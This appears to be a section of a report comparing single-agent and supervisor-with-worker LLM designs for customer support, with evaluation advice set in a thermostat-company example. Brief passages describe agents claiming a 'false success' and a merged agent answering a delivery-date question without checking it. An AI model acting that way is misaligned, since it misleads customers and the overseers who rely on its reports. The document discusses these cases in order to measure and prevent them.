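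Under the same limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 220 to 290 thinking tokens as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a planner with workers in sequence. The planner and workers scored lower despite doing about twice as much thinking. Tran and Kiela also tried a prompt that told the single agent to list the question's ambiguities, propose interpretations and choose one before answering. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, this raised Flash's score on the harder questions from 33.4% to 36.9% but lowered Qwen3's from 27.1% to 23.9%. A fair test therefore requires looking for such improvements to the single agent separately for each model.

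The two designs often failed on different questions. Of 1,175 harder questions, Flash answered 265 correctly with both designs, 124 only as a single agent and 72 only with workers in sequence. In the 72 cases where only the workers succeeded, they had considered about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single agent. They had usually drifted away from the question in the 124 cases they got wrong and the single agent got right. In 23 of those 124, the workers' reasoning contained the right answer, but the final answer left it out. A supervisor that combines reports can lose a correct finding in the same way.

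The study covers text questions without tools, so it does not test the device worker's main job, reading a log that the supervisor never opens.

### The information argument

Tran and Kiela also explain why a single agent should have the advantage. Let Y be the correct answer, C the single agent's full context, and M a message another agent writes after reading C.

1. The writer of M has read only C, so M can tell a reader about Y only what C already contains.
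2. Let I(Y; X) be the information that X gives about Y, meaning how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. A theorem called the data processing inequality then says that I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).
3. An agent that has C can imitate any agent that has only M. It writes the same message for itself and then decides by the same rule.
4. The lowest error rate possible with C is therefore no higher than the lowest possible with M.

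In the thermostat case, C includes an order record with two shipments. If the orders worker reports only that a parcel is late, even a highly skilled supervisor can't learn about the second shipment from the report. A perfect report would include it and be as good as the record for deciding about the refund, but no better.

The argument assumes an agent that makes perfect use of its context, and real models don't. If C′ is the part of C that the model effectively uses, then C′ and M each contain at most as much information as C, but either may contain more than the other. A worker's summary can therefore help a model that overlooks things in a long record.

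Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the context given to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the workers running in sequence. The gap narrowed at 50%, and at 70% the workers were clearly better. Replacing tokens with a mask symbol had a similar effect. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent kept a smaller lead throughout. Old invoices in a support case are more like these added sentences than like random tokens, so the thermostat company has little reason, based on this experiment, to expect a gain from workers.

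The argument also fails when workers fetch new information, such as the device worker's log, because M then contains facts that were never in C. However, a single agent can open the same log, which makes it part of C, and the argument then applies again. Fetching favors workers only if the single agent can't do the same lookups, for instance because it would run out of time or context, or lacks permission.

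Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a related result for discussion. If all agents have the same context and no outside tools, their messages can't add information about the answer, however long they talk. Messages can add information only if the agents hold different evidence, though each piece may look useless by itself. Suppose three agents each see one coin and must say whether the number of heads is odd. They need to combine all three observations, because any two reveal nothing about the answer. The refund is similar, since neither the number of charges nor the number of shipments alone shows whether the company charged too much.

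Giving agents different evidence helps only if they pass it on and interpret it correctly. In an experiment that split evidence among agents, debate did better than a vote with a smaller budget, but worse than a placebo in which the messages had the wrong content and worse than guessing among the four options.

The proof also doesn't show which design performs better with the same number of tokens. A real model can gain from thinking longer about the same text, and talking to other agents is one way to do that, so the comparison has to come from experiments. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment on university-level exam questions, debate scored 1.5 points lower than a vote that used the same number of tokens.

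### Teams that cost ten times as much

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared a vote among five answers with six systems that design their own teams of agents. They used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model on science questions, mathematics, software repair and web research. The vote usually matched or beat the teams, often at less than a tenth of their cost, including the search for a good team. The teams did clearly better only on very hard mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A vote with GPT-5 also beat the best teams of GPT-4o agents and used less than half as many tokens. A company with a weak model may therefore gain more by switching to a better model than by adding agents.

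The tests might not have suited teams, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built one that does. Each of its 588 problems contains long tables of stock prices and several investors' trades, and asks which investor could first, or last, have reached a given profit or loss. A separate agent can work out each investor's date without knowing about the others. The vote still beat the self-designed teams, in which many roles duplicated each other. Some of these teams amounted to little more than a vote.

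A team of agents that the researchers designed by hand gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than the vote, except with GPT-4o, whose reasoning was too weak. One model turned the problem into a fixed form. Ordinary code then started two agents for each investor, one to find the prices and one to calculate, and picked the winner. Like this task, the device diagnosis has independent parts and a lot of text that most agents don't need. The company can also have code do most of the supervisor's work, as the researchers did.

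### Anthropic's advice to use fewer workers

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* advised companies to consider moving planners, routers and single-domain workers back into one agent that loads its skills and tools on demand. When Anthropic compared designs in several companies' systems, one agent with skills often did better than both an agent with a single long prompt and a supervisor with workers, frequently at a lower cost and with a shorter wait. Anthropic's earlier *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* made a stronger claim about the same comparisons, saying that the single agent "consistently" did better.

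One customer found that its system ran about twice as fast with a single agent. Another used a dozen specialist workers in its customer assistant, which added delays and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. Anthropic attributes many such designs to the way companies are organized. Each department builds its own agent, and a central team then puts a supervisor on top. This often leads to overlapping workers that no one owns, contradictory instructions, and tests that each department wrote for its own part. The thermostat company's original workers for orders, billing and devices also matched its departments.

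Anthropic does not name the customers, as the German site KIberblick points out in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), so outsiders can't check the comparisons. KIberblick also notes that Anthropic's article promotes the company's own tools for the conversion. But Anthropic charges by the token, so advice that lowers token use costs it some revenue. The advice agrees with Tran and Kiela's results and with Li's smaller experiments on skills, but how much a given company would gain from it is unknown.

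Anthropic still recommends workers in three situations:

- A single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up.
- Several tasks can run in parallel, each in a fresh context that the software can throw away afterwards.
- A single agent has trouble choosing tools, or its instructions contradict each other.

The commerce guide also covers companies that already have a separate agent with strict legal requirements, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *Anthropic开源电商Agent首曝实测数据*. The guide recommends that the main agent hand the whole conversation over to that agent instead of switching back and forth.

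Loading skills on demand can also fail. PagerDuty, which makes software for handling technical outages, split its programming standards into separate skills and tested the change with repeated runs. Quality was the same when the agent loaded the right skill, but in a handful of runs it loaded none and worked without the standards, with no warning that this had happened. To avoid this, the commerce guide recommends putting any instruction that more than a third of requests need in the system prompt and the rest in skills. For the thermostat company, the refund rules probably belong in the system prompt and the wifi troubleshooting steps in a skill.

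### OpenHands' argument

Neubig argued for single agents in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, written on behalf of OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, before skills existed and when GPT-4o was a leading model. Neubig's example is CodeR, which repairs software with a manager and four other agents that reproduce the fault, locate it, edit the code and verify the repair. If the verifier needs to search for the fault itself, it has no tool to do so. A summary from the agent that located the fault may leave out something the editor needs. The developers also have to maintain a separate prompt, and often separate code, for every role.

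Neubig suggests joining the specialists' prompts together and giving them to one agent with a few general tools, such as writing code, running it and browsing the web. Because long prompts cost more and could distract the model, Neubig proposes retrieving only the relevant instructions, but leaves open how best to do this. Skills are one method. Neubig still favors several agents when one of them has privileged information, or when they act for different people. The thermostat company's agent should therefore stay separate from a courier company's agent, but the thermostat company's billing and orders agents act for the same company, so that reason doesn't apply to them. Neubig argues from experience with OpenHands and gives no measurements.

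### Three versions to test

The thermostat company should test at least three versions on the same cases.

| Version | Tools | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, everything loaded | All 36 in the context | All in the system prompt |
| One agent, loading on demand | A few loaded, the rest through search | Common rules in the system prompt, the rest as skills |
| Supervisor and device worker | 24 for the supervisor, 12 for the worker | Each agent has its own |

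Without the version that loads on demand, the company could credit the supervisor for a gain that comes from shorter lists. All versions should use the same model, the same underlying tools, and the same checks before a refund. The software runs each version against copies of the databases so that no test pays out real money. If a model plays the customer, it should be the same one throughout, because Yang and Shi's results changed depending on which model played that role.

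The company should set the budget by cost, including the discount for cached text. Suppose the supervisor version costs 30 cents per case and the single agent costs 20. The company can let the single agent spend the other 10 cents checking its draft in a fresh context or making a second diagnosis. If the single agent does equally well for 20 cents, it is already the better choice.

The company should also tune each version the same amount, for example with five rounds of changes to each, using practice cases that don't appear in the final test. Tuning on a few cases can make an agent worse on the rest, as seems to have happened to Gottesman and colleagues' single agent.

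### What to count

The share of cases resolved correctly is the main result, but it does not show which errors a design prevents. The company should therefore count four kinds of error separately.

| Error | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Invented fact | Match every date, amount and diagnosis with a tool result |
| Wrong tool | Compare the calls with a correctly handled case, and have a person judge any other route |
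| Wrong arguments | Compare the values in each call with those in the case |
| False success | Compare what the reply promises with the final state of the databases |

The company should count errors per case, because a supervisor system often makes more calls than a single agent. A single agent that makes 12 calls per case and gets 5% of them wrong makes 0.6 errors per case. A supervisor system that makes 24 calls and gets 3% wrong makes 0.72, despite its lower error rate per call. It also helps to count errors that reached the customer or changed a database separately from those that an agent corrected in time.

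A design can also avoid errors by doing less. Yang and Shi's supervisor system, for example, often left necessary changes undone. An agent that answers "I will look into it" makes nothing up but leaves the case unresolved, so a test should count unresolved cases separately from errors.

The company should report the typical waiting time, the time within which 95% of cases finish, and the cost per correctly resolved case. Speed alone can mislead. In an example from Anthropic's article that KIberblick describes, a support agent became faster after its workers were merged, partly because it answered a question about a delivery date itself instead of checking with the shipping specialist.

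### Why one run per case misleads

The same agent can solve a case on one run and fail on the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly in four runs each, they averaged 85.8%.

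Kelly and colleagues use two measures. If a model is right in c of n runs, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

is the chance that at least one of k runs is right, and

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

is the chance that all k are right. For a model that is right in five of six runs, the chance of success is 83% on one run, 100% for at least one of four, and only 33% for all four. A support company needs the chance that all runs are right, because a customer gets only one reply and can't pick the best of four.

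Repeated runs also show how failures are distributed. If a model failed 3% of the time at random, it would get all 16 answers in a group right in 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of groups. The best models did much better, so their failures were concentrated in certain questions. For the thermostat company, a case that fails every time points to a missing fact, tool or rule, while one that fails only sometimes may improve with a second attempt or a check.

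The exact figures do not apply to customer support. The questions require no tools, 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. But a support case has many more steps at which two runs can differ.

Running each of the three versions four times on 200 cases takes 2,400 runs, or $720 at 30 cents each. Suppose two versions both solve 90% of cases on an average run, but one always fails the same 20 cases while the other fails at random. The first solves 90% of cases all four times, and the second only about 66% (0.9⁴). A single run of each would show about 90% for both.

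Running one case four times tests only that case, so repeated runs do not replace additional cases. The company should compare the two versions case by case. Suppose that, in 200 cases, the supervisor solves 24 that the single agent fails, and the single agent solves 12 that the supervisor fails. The supervisor leads by six percentage points, but if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still arise about 7% of the time. With 25 cases, even larger gaps can arise by chance. Bernstein, a program that coordinates several programming agents, showed only a small advantage on 25 tasks. Its developers call the advantage non-significant and do not advertise it as a win.

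### Removing workers one at a time

If the supervisor version does better than the single agent, the company still needs to know which parts help. It can remove the device worker and give its tools to the supervisor, then restore the worker and remove the separate checker. For the original design with three workers, it would run three reduced versions, each without one worker. A worker whose removal doesn't change the results only adds cost. The company should test removals together before making them permanent, because two parts may prevent the same errors, so that removing either one does no harm but removing both does.

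Anthropic's steps for merging an existing system are similar, according to KIberblick. The company first collects about ten example cases with known good results. It then begins with workers that wait for each other's results, use the same data or often run together, which in the thermostat case means orders and billing. It merges one worker at a time and checks which cases changed, since an unchanged average can hide new failures. Ten cases are enough to start but can reveal only large differences, because each counts for ten points. Repeated runs also matter, because in one of Anthropic's examples a new failure appeared in only one of two runs.

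The result applies only to the model the company tested. Loading tools on demand helped Claude Opus 4.5 much less than Opus 4, so a newer model may not need a remedy that an older one did. Newer models can also do better with a supervisor than results from older ones suggest, as three did in Kim and colleagues' web research tests. The company should therefore keep the cases and scoring fixed and rerun all versions whenever it changes the model or renames a tool.
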